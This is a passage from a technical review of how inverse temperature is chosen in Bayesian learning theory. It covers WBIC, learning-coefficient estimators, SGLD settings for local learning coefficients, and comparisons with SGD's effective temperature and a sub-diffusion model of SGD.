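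Since ν is positive, Imai proposes estimating it from the same samples and correcting WBIC accordingly. For the first pine model, the correction moved the log evidence from −308.09 to −310.10, almost exactly the true value of −310.13. For a mixture of two normal distributions, it removed a little over half of the error at both n = 50 and n = 200.

The correction targets only the two leading terms of the evidence, though, and the evidence also has bounded terms. In the normal-mean example, ν is ½. With v = 1 and n = 100, adding ½ changes the error in the free energy from −0.11 to +0.39. With v = 100, it reduces the error from −2.30 to −1.80. Whether the correction helps therefore depends on the prior, which Imai's formula leaves out. Imai lists the remaining terms as future work.

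### Estimating λ from the spread of the loss

A single temperature can also give λ. Differentiating E_β[nL_n] with respect to β gives minus the variance of the total loss, and differentiating λ/β gives −λ/β². Equating them suggests the estimator

**λ ≈ β² Var_β(nL_n), at β = 1/log n.**

*Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (Imai, 2019) proposes an estimator of the learning coefficient λ, also called the real log canonical threshold. The estimator is the limit of Watanabe's two-temperature formula as the temperatures approach each other. Imai compared methods for estimating λ on a mixture of two normal distributions fitted to data from a single normal distribution, where λ is exactly 0.75.

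| Method | Sampler runs | Mean, n = 50 | Mean, n = 1,000 | Standard deviation, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance at 1/log n | 1 | 0.835 | 0.764 | 0.139 |
| Half the effective number of parameters (variance at β = 1) | 1 | 0.866 | 0.786 | 0.272 |
| Temperatures 1/log n and 2/log n | 2 | 0.863 | 0.777 | 0.137 |
| The same, second temperature by reweighting | 1 | 1.148 | 1.026 | 0.131 |

The variance estimator had the smallest bias of these, but its standard deviation was the same at n = 1,000 as at n = 50. *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (Hayashi, Kutsuna and Takamuku, 2025) restates the reason, which is that the estimator's error shrinks only as 1/√log n. Imai reduced the standard deviation to 0.013 by averaging over 100 simulated datasets. This is possible when one can generate new data from a candidate model, but not with only a single real dataset.

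*Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) calls Imai's formula the heat-capacity estimator. It also describes methods that fit a slope across several temperatures around 1/log n. It adds a version that allows for curvature, because the effective λ changes with temperature at finite n.

Hayashi and colleagues use the same samples for a different purpose. Watanabe's other criterion, WAIC, estimates the test loss of the predictions at T = 1 and normally needs samples from that posterior. They prove that, averaged over datasets,

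n·WAIC = WBIC − λ(log n − 1) + ν(1/log n),

up to a vanishing error. One sampling run at T = log n can therefore supply estimates of both the evidence and the test loss at T = 1. The difficulty is that log n multiplies any error in λ. Once they replace λ by Imai's estimate, their error bound grows as √log n, while the contribution of λ to n·WAIC does not grow at all.

### Singular fluctuation as specific heat

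In physics, the specific heat of a system measures how much its energy changes with temperature, and it equals β² times the variance of the energy. In *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning*, Plummer (2026) argues that the singular fluctuation is the Bayesian version of this quantity, with the total loss as the energy. The analogy is useful, but the identity is wrong. The proof replaces the sum of the variances of the individual log-likelihoods with the variance of their sum, ignoring the covariances between examples.

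For a normal mean with a flat prior at β = 1, the individual variances sum to 1, which gives the correct ν = ½. The variance of the total is only ½, which would give ν = ¼.

Imai's formula shows what the specific heat actually is. Differentiating the average total loss, λ/β − ν(β) plus a constant, gives

β² Var_β(nL_n) = λ + β²ν′(β),

where ν′ is the rate at which ν changes with β. (Imai cites the case β = 1 from earlier work by Watanabe.) The specific heat is thus the learning coefficient plus a correction, and the correction is zero in regular models and negligible at WBIC's temperature if n is large enough. The singular fluctuation enters only through its slope.

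Plummer's simulations don't depend on the identity. In a normal mixture and a low-rank regression, the gap between test and training loss agreed with 2ν/n, the value predicted by the standard definition, within the sampling error.

A companion paper, *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (Plummer, 2026), lists the two quantities in separate rows of a table and describes WBIC as a "special temperature probe". It also points to a weakness of any method that relies on one temperature. In a mixture, a low-rank regression and a network with ten hidden units, the posterior reorganised as β rose. In the network, for example, redundant units became inactive. If such a change happens between 1/log n and 1, the average loss no longer follows a single λ/β curve, and its value at 1/log n can then approximate the integral poorly, however well the sampler works.

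### Why this temperature says nothing about prediction

The derivation of 1/log n does not involve new data. This value approximates the inverse temperature β* at which the expected log-likelihood under the tempered posterior equals its average over β from 0 to 1, and a different integral would give a different value. Friel and colleagues show that the tempered posterior at β* is equally far, in KL divergence, from the prior and the ordinary posterior. There is no reason to expect the best predictions at that point.

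In simple models, setting β = 1/log n does little harm to predictions. McLatchie and colleagues found in a numerical example that predictions stop depending on β once it passes a threshold that shrinks roughly as n^(−1/2). At n = 50,000, n^(−1/2) is 0.0045, well below the 1/log n value of 0.092.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments of the previous section, by contrast, the best temperature for neural networks was about 0.08, more than a hundred times colder than WBIC's 10.8. That section roughly estimated the excess training loss at T = 1 as 0.11 per image. At T = 10.8, the estimate grows to about 1.2, roughly half the loss of random guessing. A network sampled at this temperature would classify badly, but its loss would still be the right quantity to average when estimating the evidence. Researchers who estimate local learning coefficients also sample networks near T = log n, because they want λ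 rather than good predictions.

### Comparison with SGD's temperature

SGD and WBIC can both be warm, but their temperatures scale differently with n, so they are hard to equate. With a fixed learning rate, batch size and noise level, SGD's trace temperature nη Tr(C)/(2Bd) is proportional to n, while WBIC's temperature is log n. In the common unit nβ, SGD's value therefore stays constant as the dataset grows, while WBIC's grows as n/log n.

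For the earlier example with B = 128, η = 0.1 and a noise variance of 1 in every direction, SGD's nβ is 2,560:

| n | T of SGD | T of WBIC | nβ of WBIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.0 | 8.5 | 590 |
| 26,000 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 2,560 |
| 50,000 | 19.5 | 10.8 | 4,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 391 | 13.8 | 72,000 |

The temperatures agree only at about 26,000 examples, because n/log n keeps rising with n. This crossing depends on the noise, and would move to about 3.9 million examples if the variance were 0.01 instead of 1. Agreement at one training-set size therefore reflects that particular recipe and dataset, and one should expect to find such coincidences after checking enough recipes and datasets.

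To keep SGD at WBIC's temperature, one would have to lower η/B in proportion to (log n)/n. Going from 50,000 to 500,000 examples would mean dividing η/B by about 8.2. Smith and Le found that the best batch size grew in proportion to n, which corresponds to dividing η/B by 10 and holds T constant. The SGD baseline on CIFAR-10 doesn't match WBIC's temperature either, since its estimated temperature started somewhere between 0.14 and 7 and fell as the learning rate dropped.

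If a Langevin sampler's step size and injected noise are fixed, its τ stays constant, so T = nτ grows linearly with n, as it does for SGD.

Ohzeki (2026), in *Non-Equilibrium Model Selection via Finite-Time Thermodynamics*, extends WBIC to learners that stop before reaching equilibrium. Ohzeki replaces the posterior with the distribution of the learner's final parameters and writes its density as exp(−nL_R) times a smooth factor, where L_R is an "effective loss" that depends on the algorithm and the number of steps. Applying Watanabe's argument to L_R gives a finite-time free energy with its own learning coefficient. This requires L_R to be analytic, which Ohzeki presents as a modelling assumption.

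Here too, the free energy is estimated from an average taken at inverse temperature 1/log n, but this value does not describe the learner's noise. By construction, the learner's own distribution has β = 1 with respect to L_R, whatever the learning rate and batch size. Sampling at β = 1/log n would require knowing L_R, and therefore the density of the parameters that training produces, which is much harder to obtain than the training loss.

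## SGLD temperatures used to estimate local learning coefficients

WBIC averages the loss over the whole parameter space, which no sampler can cover for a large neural network. Researchers also usually want to know how degenerate the loss is around a network's trained parameters. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapts Watanabe's method to this purpose by running a Langevin sampler close to those parameters, which requires choosing a temperature.

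### The estimator

Let w* be the trained parameters. The sampler draws from the local posterior

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²).

The second term is a Gaussian pull towards w* with strength γ, which keeps the samples in its neighbourhood. The estimate of the local learning coefficient is then

**λ̂ = nβ (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)).**

The average excess loss under a tempered posterior is about λ/(nβ), so multiplying it by nβ gives roughly λ, the learning coefficient. Lau and colleagues set β = 1/log n, where the average total loss approximates the free energy. They show that this approximation still holds when a Gaussian prior centered at w* replaces a hard boundary around it. They only conjecture that the resulting coefficient equals the LLC, under conditions on the prior's strength γ that they leave to future work.

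In this literature the SGLD update, with batches of m examples, is

w ← w − (ε/2)[nβ ĝ(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √ε ξ.

Apart from the pull, this is the SGLD update from the first section with a learning rate of εnβ/2 and τ = 1/(nβ).

### Why nβ became a single setting

The sampler and the estimator contain n and β only as a product, so the user needs to choose just nβ and γ. For a language model, it is unclear what n should be, because one can count tokens or sequences, and the sampler often sees only a small part of the training data. Lau and colleagues departed from their own rule in a test on a small transformer, which they trained on about 5 billion tokens. They used β = 1/log 100, where 100 was the training batch size.

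*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) gives a practical reason to use other values of β, which is that SGLD behaves better. A short calculation shows why. In the steepest direction, with curvature h, each step shrinks the displacement from w* by a fraction ε(nβh + γ)/2, which must stay below 2 for the sampler to be stable. In a flat direction only γ pulls the sampler back, so it needs about 2/(εγ) steps to settle. Together, these conditions require at least about (nβh + γ)/(2γ) steps. With h = 100, γ = 1 and β = 1/log n for 50,000 examples, that is about 230,000 steps. With the same h, nβ = 300 and γ = 50,000, it is about one.

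Watanabe's expansion for β = β₀/log n allows some of this freedom. Substituting it into the estimator gives

λ̂ ≈ λ + U_n √(λβ₀/(2 log n)).

A warmer sampler (a smaller β₀) therefore reduces random error from the particular dataset. But if nβ stays fixed as n grows, β₀ shrinks towards zero, a case the theorem does not cover.

### Values in use

Other methods now use the same local posterior. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much one training example affects the loss on another by measuring how the two losses vary together across samples from this posterior. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) uses similar covariances to reweight the training data of a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers according to human preferences. The reward model is based on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with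 9 billion parameters.

The fourth column of the table gives the dataset size for which β = 1/log n would produce the same nβ. The last column gives γ/(nβ), the curvature at which the loss and the Gaussian pull constrain the sampler equally.

| Study, model and purpose | nβ | γ | Equivalent n | γ/(nβ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues, deep linear networks, accuracy test | 8,700 or 72,000 | 1 | 100,000 or 1,000,000 | 0.0001 or less |
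| Lau and colleagues, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, LLC during training | 4,600 | 1 | 50,000 | 0.0002 |
| Lau and colleagues, ReLU network on MNIST, LLC after training | 5,500 | 100 | 60,000 | 0.02 |
| Kreer and colleagues, Inception-v1 on ImageNet, influence between photographs | 10 | 1,000 | 36 | 100 |
| Kreer and colleagues, Pythia language models, cost comparison | 30 | 300 | 150 | 10 |
| Kreer and colleagues, ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, predicting retraining | 200 | 10,000 | 1,460 | 50 |
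| Wang and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B, reweighting data | 300 | 50,000 | 2,300 | 170 |
| Kreer and colleagues, Pythia-14M, predicting retraining | 800 | 50,000 | 7,100 | 60 |
| Kreer and colleagues, Pythia-2.8B, influence between tokens | 2,000 | 7,000 | 19,800 | 3.5 |

Most of the later settings are much warmer than the WBIC setting, β = 1/log n. The Pythia-14M experiment is an exception. It used 4,096 training sequences, for which WBIC would give nβ ≈ 490, so its nβ of 800 is somewhat colder. The reward model had 74,508 training pairs, for which WBIC would give nβ ≈ 6,600. At nβ = 300, the temperature is about 250, compared with 11 for WBIC. An nβ below about 2.72 would not match WBIC for any dataset, because that is the minimum of n/log n.

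For language models, the appropriate nβ also depends on whether the loss of a sequence is summed or averaged over its tokens. Kreer and colleagues use the sum, so for sequences of 150 tokens, nβ = 30 in their convention is equivalent to about 4,500 with the average loss per token.

### Temperature as resolution

A free nβ can be interpreted as setting how fine a structure in the loss the sampler can resolve. If two parameter settings differ in average loss by δ, their probabilities under the tempered posterior differ by a factor of exp(nβδ). Features of the loss much smaller than 1/(nβ) therefore have almost no effect on the samples. This scale is 0.1 at nβ = 10 and about 0.003 at nβ = 300.

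For example, the one-parameter loss w⁴ + 0.05w² is quadratic at its minimum, so its true learning coefficient is 1/2. Further away it looks like w⁴, whose coefficient is 1/4. Without a Gaussian pull, the estimator gives 0.28 at nβ = 10, 0.36 at 300, 0.46 at 4,600 and 0.50 at 100,000. At high temperature (low nβ), the sampler spreads so widely that the small quadratic term has little effect on the estimate.

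Chen and Murfet develop this idea for language models. They treat the probabilities of continuations given contexts as a linear map and split it into modes, which are patterns in the data ranked by strength. Leaving out the weakest modes gives a simplified "effective" distribution of text. SGLD depends on the data only through the gradients of the loss, which the weakest modes barely affect. Under assumptions about this insensitivity, they prove that LLC estimates are unaffected by modes below a data-dependent threshold. They therefore describe the inverse temperature as a resolution dial. The estimate measures the geometry of the effective distribution, which would explain why it can be reliable at parameters that don't exactly minimise the true loss.

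Under this interpretation, no single value of nβ is correct, and estimates at different values measure different quantities. The interpretation gives no reason to expect nβ to match the value implied by SGD's effective temperature.

### Temperature as effective dataset size

Kreer and colleagues also mention the resolution interpretation, but offer another. A Bayesian posterior weights the data by the number of training examples, while gradient-based training may give the data a different total weight. They use β to account for this difference and tune nβ as a single number.

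Taken literally, this reading makes nβ measurable. If SGD sampled a tempered posterior, its effective dataset size would be that posterior's nβ, which is 2Bd/(η Tr C) at the trace temperature. This effective size differs from the equivalent n in the table. For example, the ordinary posterior for 200 images has an nβ of 200, and so does WBIC's posterior for 1,460 images.

### What else limits the resolution

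The Gaussian pull limits the resolution as well. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, write out the estimate for a quadratic loss with curvatures h_i:

λ̂ = ½ Σ nβh_i/(nβh_i + γ).

A direction contributes almost ½ if its curvature is far above γ/(nβ) and almost nothing if its curvature is far below. In the table, this threshold ranges from about 0.00001 to 170. At the upper end, the Gaussian pull determines the samples in all but the steepest directions.

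Ji and colleagues measured the curvatures of all 144 components (attention heads and feed-forward layers) of Pythia-1B, a language model, at 154 points in training. They scaled each weight by the typical size of the weights around it. Up to nβ/γ ≈ 10, the estimated local learning coefficient was proportional to nβ times the total curvature. When nβ/γ was between 10,000 and 1,000,000, the estimate grew as roughly the 0.6 power of that ratio. The curvatures had no gap between large and small values, so the estimate never levelled off at a single λ.

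The estimate also tracked different things at different values of nβ. Ji and colleagues compared it with the change in the model's predictions on a bracket-matching task when they removed a component. The total curvature mostly followed a trend shared by the whole model, while the estimate at large nβ was more specific to each component. These results come from one model and one artificial task, but they support treating the choice of nβ as a choice of what to measure.

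Short sampling runs have a similar effect to a strong pull. For ResNet-18, Lau and colleagues used ε = 2 × 10⁻⁷ and, in most experiments, 3,000 steps. In a direction of curvature h, each step reduces the distance to w* by a fraction εnβh/2, or 0.00046h. Over 3,000 steps, only directions with curvature above about 0.7 settle. Reaching the nominal threshold of 0.0002 would take millions of steps, so run length determines the resolution in that experiment.

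### Tests of accuracy and sensitivity

Deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices without any nonlinearity, are the main test case because mathematicians have derived their learning coefficients. Lau and colleagues generated more than 500 of them, with between about 1,000 and 100 million parameters. Their estimates at β = 1/log n were close to the theoretical values, and remained accurate when SGD had found w*. They had to reduce the step size from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁸ as the networks grew. They discarded the first 90% of each run, and some runs diverged.

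One recommendation is to choose the step size so that a standard test for discretisation errors would accept 90–95% of steps. The printed advice to increase the step size when acceptance is too low is backwards, because larger steps cause more rejections.

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that the theoretical values in this test were the smallest coefficient among all the minima, so they were only lower bounds at the minimum tested. They built a benchmark with a known exact coefficient at each chosen point and used it to compare five samplers over a range of step sizes. Plain SGLD could give accurate averages, but many of its runs diverged at those step sizes. RMSProp-SGLD, which scales the step for each weight by the recent size of its gradient, was accurate over a wider range. Wang and colleagues used this sampler for the reward model.

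The errors also depended on how degenerate the minimum was. Plain SGLD underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate points but was accurate at more typical ones, where RMSProp-SGLD overestimated it. Existing convergence proofs assume that the gradient grows at most linearly far from the minimum. They don't apply here because the loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore regard the success of local sampling as unexplained.

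In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that SGLD at standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When they made the Gaussian pull strong enough to prevent this, the samples reflected only that pull. Wang and colleagues warn that theory gives few guarantees about how closely their samples follow the intended posterior.

Kreer and colleagues tested how sensitive their method is to temperature. They retrained a ResNet-9 network 100 times on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and measured how well the method predicted the retrained networks' losses. Scores stayed stable for nβ from 100 to 3,000 and γ from 1,000 to 100,000, provided that they discarded the first 100 steps and the loss had levelled off.

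The strong pull may explain this stability. Near a quadratic minimum, the covariance between the losses of examples i and j is approximately

g_i · (nβH + γI)⁻¹ g_j,

where g_i and g_j are their gradients and H is the Hessian of the average loss. If γ is much larger than nβh in nearly every direction, this becomes g_i · g_j/γ. The temperature drops out, and the method reduces to comparing gradients. Consistent with this, simple dot products of gradients gave similar scores in each repetition of the experiment.

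The same method was more sensitive on Pythia-14M, a small language model. After a wide search over settings, its best score was 0.11, compared with 0.20 for gradient dot products and 0.22 for EK-FAC, which approximates the inverse Hessian. The standard deviations were 0.11 to 0.13, so the ranking is uncertain. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to their limited understanding of how nβ, γ and the step size interact.

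### Minibatch noise inside the sampler

In SGLD, minibatch noise adds to the chosen temperature, and here the increase depends on nβ. In a direction where single-example gradients have variance c, each step adds minibatch noise of variance (εnβ/2)²c/m to the injected noise of variance ε. The ratio of the two is

**ε(nβ)²c/(4m).**

If this ratio is 0.5, the sampler's temperature is 50% higher than intended. In directions where the loss is quadratic and the localizing pull is weak, the excess loss also rises by 50%. The estimator still multiplies by the nominal nβ, so it overestimates those directions' contribution to λ by 50%.

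The ratio equals 1 when the sampler's learning rate, εnβ/2, is 2m/(nβc), which is also the learning rate at which SGD with the same batch size would sample at inverse temperature nβ without added noise. For the injected noise to set the temperature, SGLD must therefore use a learning rate well below this value.

| Experiment | ε | m | nβ | Minibatch noise relative to injected noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
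| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,048 | 4,600 | 0.0005c |
| ReLU network on MNIST | 10⁻⁵ | 512 | 5,500 | 0.15c |
| Pythia-2.8B | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 | 2,000 | 0.013c |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10⁻⁷ | 16 | 300 | 0.00014c |
| Small ReLU network, n = 100,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 32 | 8,700 | 5.9c |

RMSProp scaling changes the step size for each weight. At the settings for Gemma, it can enlarge the step up to tenfold, which raises the coefficient to at most 0.0014. The hidden noise is negligible for most of these experiments unless c is large. At a fixed step size, the hidden noise grows as the square of nβ, which is another reason to prefer small values of nβ.

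The last row comes from Lau and colleagues' test of whether minibatches bias the estimate. They compared SGLD with a full-batch sampler that corrects for step-size error, and the estimates agreed at every dataset size from 100 to 100,000. The estimates could agree despite the coefficient of 5.9 because the labels came from a network of the same form with no noise added, so every example's gradient vanishes at w* and c is small nearby. The test therefore provides little evidence about networks that can't fit their labels exactly, where gradient noise persists at the minimum.

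### Comparison with SGD's own nβ

At the trace temperature, SGD with momentum coefficient μ has nβ = 2B(1 − μ)/(ηc), where c is now Tr(C)/d, the noise variance averaged over all parameters. The studies above report learning rates and batch sizes but not c, so the table gives SGD's nβ as a multiple of 1/c. The last column shows the value of c at which SGD's nβ would equal the sampler's.

| Training run | SGD's nβ | Sampler's nβ | c at which they match |
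|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, η = 0.2, B = 512 | 5,120/c | 4,600 | 1.1 |
| ResNet-18, η = 0.005, B = 512 | 204,800/c | 4,600 | 44 |
| ResNet-18, η = 0.01, B = 16 | 3,200/c | 4,600 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-18, η = 0.05, B = 512, μ = 0.9 | 2,048/c | 4,600 | 0.4 |
| ReLU network on MNIST, η = 0.01, B = 512, μ = 0.9 | 10,240/c | 5,500 | 1.9 |
| ResNet-9, η = 10, B = 1,024, μ = 0.85 | 31/c | 200 | 0.15 |

The ResNet-9 row assumes that the listed learning rate multiplies the average gradient. The earlier estimate of c for a ResNet-20 was about 0.0007. If these networks were similar to that one, SGD would be about 200 to 60,000 times colder than the samplers. The true gap could be much smaller, because the ResNet-20 is a different network with weights of a different size.

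An average also hides differences between directions. In a well-specified model, the noise variance in each direction equals the curvature, so in the first row SGD would be hotter than the sampler in directions with curvature above 1.1 and colder in the others.

None of these studies sets nβ from SGD's learning rate, batch size and gradient noise. The retraining experiment comes closest, because Kreer and colleagues expect their method to predict retraining well if stochastic gradient training approximates Bayesian inference. The nβ that best predicts retraining could then serve as an estimate of SGD's effective nβ. But the scores hardly changed over a thirtyfold range of nβ, so they don't identify a temperature for SGD.

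In the ResNet-18 experiments, Lau and colleagues kept the sampler's settings fixed and varied SGD's. Raising the learning rate, lowering the batch size and raising the momentum all led to lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. All three changes raise SGD's effective temperature if the gradient noise stays the same. The estimates describe the solutions SGD reaches, not how widely it fluctuates around them.

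### Running the estimator backwards

The estimator finds λ from a known temperature. If λ is known instead, the same relation gives a temperature. Suppose that SGD at a constant learning rate has settled around w*, with an average loss Δ above the minimum. The matching tempered posterior has

**nβ = λ/Δ, T = nΔ/λ.**

In the quadratic theory, Δ = η Tr(C)/(4B), which gives T = nη Tr(C)/(4Bλ). This is the trace temperature with 2λ in place of d. The two temperatures are equal in a regular model, where λ = d/2.

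The MNIST network shows how much the matched temperature depends on λ. It has about 1.86 million parameters, and Lau and colleagues estimated its LLC at about 1,000. At the sampler's nβ of 5,500, the average excess loss is therefore about 0.18. SGD trained this network until it misclassified fewer than one in 10,000 training images, so SGD's excess loss Δ was probably far smaller. If Δ were 0.001, then λ = 1,000 would give nβ of a million and T = 0.06. Replacing λ with d/2 would give T = 0.00006. The example only illustrates the arithmetic, because SGD has no stationary distribution on cross-entropy without weight decay.

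Matching is also circular because the estimate of λ depends on nβ. In the range where Ji and colleagues found that λ̂ grows as (nβ)^0.6, the excess loss λ̂/(nβ) falls only as (nβ)^−0.4. A tenfold error in SGD's excess loss would then throw off nβ by a factor of about 300.

One can avoid choosing a value for λ by running SGLD at several temperatures and finding the one at which its average loss equals SGD's. Deep linear networks with noisy labels would make a good first test, because Hitchcock and Hoogland can compute λ exactly at each minimum. Even if the average losses match, SGD and SGLD might visit different parameters.

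### The learning rate implied for a large language model

Setting T = 1 in the equal-noise formula gives the learning rate at which SGD would sample the ordinary posterior, η = 2B/(nσ²). To apply this to a language model, count both B and n in tokens and suppose that the squared length of one token's gradient is of order 1. The variance per parameter, σ², is then about 1/d, and

η ≈ 2Bd/n.

If training makes one pass through the data, n/B is the number of steps, so the learning rate η is twice the number of parameters divided by the number of steps. The small transformer of Lau and colleagues had 3.36 million parameters and trained for 50,000 steps, which gives η ≈ 134. A model with 7 billion parameters and a million steps would need η = 14,000. Plain SGD would diverge at these rates if any curvature exceeded 2/η, which is 0.015 for the first model and 0.00014 for the second.

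At a learning rate of 0.1, the small transformer would have T ≈ 0.0007, so SGD would do little more than minimise the loss. It also wouldn't have time to reach the stationary distribution to which the formula assigns this temperature. If C = H, the learning rate times the curvature times the number of steps in one pass equals 2T, so the influence of the starting point in a typical direction would fall by only about 0.15% over the whole of training.

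Lau and colleagues actually trained the transformer with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.001. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by its recent root-mean-square size, which is about σ/√B when noise dominates. This multiplies the learning rate by √B/σ, and the temperature becomes

T ≈ nησ/(2√B).

With about 100,000 tokens per batch and the same rough value of σ, T is about 4. The estimate also assumes that the gradients of neighbouring tokens are independent, which is unlikely. Still, it shows that a learning rate that looks far too small for SGD can give a temperature near 1 under AdamW.

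## A 2026 model of SGD as a posterior tempered by the learning coefficient

In ordinary diffusion, a particle's typical distance from its starting point grows as the square root of time. The quadratic theory treats the random part of SGD's motion this way, but late in training many networks move away from their initial weights much more slowly. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) build a theory of SGD on this slower motion in *Almost Bayesian*, presented at ICLR 2026. They conclude that SGD settles locally into a tempered posterior whose temperature depends on the learning coefficient λ.

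### Diffusion through a porous medium

A molecule moving through porous rock keeps running into dead ends and narrow passages, so it spreads more slowly than in open water. Physicists describe the distance R that it covers in time t by a power law,

R(t) ∝ t^(1/d_walk),

where d_walk is the walk dimension. It is 2 for ordinary diffusion and larger for slower motion, or "sub-diffusion". At d_walk = 4, getting twice as far takes 16 times as long instead of 4 times.

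Hennick and De Baerdemacker treat the loss surface as such a medium. They trained fully connected networks on the "moons" dataset, whose points form two interlocking crescents. The weights moved faster than ordinary diffusion at first and more slowly later.

The theory derives the walk dimension from the learning coefficient λ, which sets the volume of low-loss parameters around a point, and the spectral dimension d_s, which describes how much of that volume SGD reaches. The reached volume grows as t^(d_s/2). The Alexander–Orbach relation, from the physics of porous media, then gives d_walk = 2λ/d_s.

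To get a diffusion coefficient, one chooses a length ξ over which to average out the fine structure of the loss surface. Crossing that length takes a time of about ξ^d_walk, and a diffusion coefficient is a squared distance divided by a time, so

**D = ξ²/ξ^d_walk = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s).**

Treating λ as a fractal dimension gives the wrong walk dimension at a regular minimum. With d parameters, λ is d/2. Ordinary diffusion spreads to a radius of about √t and covers a volume of about t^(d/2), so d_s = d. The relation then gives a walk dimension of 1 instead of 2. The result is off by a factor of 2 because λ measures how volume grows with the loss, and the loss grows as the square of the distance. Volume therefore grows as distance to the power 2λ.

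### From the diffusion coefficient to a posterior

The density p(w) of the weights changes according to a Fokker–Planck equation, which contains the same two flows as the Langevin argument:

∂p/∂t = ∇·(D∇p + γp∇L_n).

Hennick and De Baerdemacker call γ the friction, although it multiplies the downhill drift and so acts as a mobility. They write the second term with a minus sign, which would concentrate probability where the loss is highest, but their solution has the correct sign.

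To produce sub-diffusion, they replace the time derivative on the left with a fractional derivative, which depends on the whole history of p and gives older changes less weight. This slows the approach to the steady state without changing the steady state itself, since p has stopped changing there and the left side is zero. If D is roughly constant over a region, the solution is

p_s(w) ∝ exp(−γL_n(w)/D).

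Because D depends on λ, the condition requires λ to be roughly constant in the region. Hennick and De Baerdemacker expect this to hold except during abrupt changes in training.

They then set γ = 1 "for simplicity" and raise p_s to the power nD. The result is proportional to exp(−nL_n), the likelihood, and multiplying by a prior gives the Bayesian posterior. SGD's own distribution is therefore the likelihood raised to the power 1/(nD), which means

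**T = nD, nβ = 1/D.**

The algebra works for any D because the power nD cancels it. Tests need to check whether SGD's distribution is an exponential of the loss and whether D follows the formula above.

### A temperature of at least n

Hennick and De Baerdemacker also argue that d_s ≤ λ. The exponent 2 − 2λ/d_s is then zero or negative, so D is at least 1 for any ξ below 1. T is then at least n and nβ is at most 1, so the whole training set has no more weight than a single example.

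Such a distribution hardly depends on the data. At nβ = 1, a perfect two-class classifier (loss 0) has only twice the probability density of one that guesses at random (loss log 2). Random guessing occupies far more of the parameter space, so nearly all samples would classify badly, unlike SGD runs that converge.

The equal-noise formula, T = nησ²/(2B), gives a very different temperature for the paper's moons experiment. With 512 examples, a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.01, T is about 0.02σ², so the gradient variance σ² would have to be about 25,600 per weight for T to reach 512.

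Setting γ = 1 is valid if D uses the same unit of time, because T = nD/γ depends on D and γ only through their ratio. If one step counts as a time η, the drift is −∇L_n, so γ = 1 and D should be ησ²/(2B). If one step counts as one unit of time, as when one plots displacement against the number of steps, γ is η and D should be η²σ²/(2B). The paper's first equation defines γ as the learning rate. Under that definition the temperature is even higher, since D ≥ 1 then gives T ≥ n/η, which is 51,200 for the moons runs.

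The formula for D also omits a constant. Written in full, the power law is R = K t^(1/d_walk), and repeating the derivation gives

D = K^d_walk · ξ^(2 − d_walk).

The learning rate, the batch size and the gradient noise all affect K. Without K, ordinary diffusion has D = 1 in every network. In the example used earlier (η = 0.1, B = 128, σ² = 1), SGD's nβ is 2,560, whereas the formula without K gives 1. Hennick and De Baerdemacker reasonably describe their expression as a scaling law and not an exact relation, but a scaling law can't determine the absolute value of a temperature.

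Without K, whether slower motion raises or lowers D depends on the units of the weights. Slower motion lowers D if ξ is above 1 and raises it if ξ is below 1. Hennick and De Baerdemacker remark that D is higher when λ is small, which is true only for ξ above 1, but they fit ξ = 0.5. At that value, the walk dimension, and hence the temperature, approaches infinity as the weights stop moving.

The Einstein relation gives a further reason to doubt that obstacles change the temperature. Under this relation, a diffusion coefficient D equals mobility γ times temperature. Obstacles in a porous medium slow both the downhill drift and the random motion, so their effects cancel in the ratio D/γ, and a trapped particle has the same temperature as a free one. An earlier version of the paper cites this relation but sets the mobility to 1, which leaves all of the slowing in D. SGD isn't in thermal equilibrium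 and need not obey the relation, but if it doesn't, one has to measure its drift as well as its spread.

### Where the learning rate and batch size went

The ratio η/B does not appear in the formula for D, only in an appendix proof that a single number can replace the full matrix of diffusion coefficients late in training. The theory also assumes large batches, so that minibatch noise does not dominate the motion. No term in D falls to zero as the batch size grows, even though full-batch training has no minibatch noise to produce a temperature.

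The learning rate could still act through d_s. In experiments on MNIST, it correlated substantially with d_s and only weakly with λ. However, in the quadratic theory, T doubles when η doubles. With ξ = 0.5, doubling D requires the walk dimension to rise by exactly 1, for example from 3 to 4. Each doubling of the learning rate would therefore have to reduce the exponent with which the weights spread by the right amount, in this example from 1/3 to 1/4. The theory gives no reason why this would happen.

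### The comparison with SGLD

Hennick and De Baerdemacker compared SGD with SGLD, a Bayesian sampler, on a small problem. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 units on the 512 moons points for 200 epochs from each of 500 random starting points, and discarded the runs that did not converge. Then they started SGLD from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and lowest estimated λ. In each sampling run, they discarded 200 steps and kept 1,000 samples, ten steps apart.

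They chose ξ = 0.5 by minimising the KL divergence between the two distributions, which was 0.009 at that value. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, was 0.002, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL, was 0.003. The network has about 4,400 parameters, and 500 runs are far too few to estimate a density in that many dimensions, so they must have computed these figures from a much simpler summary of the samples.

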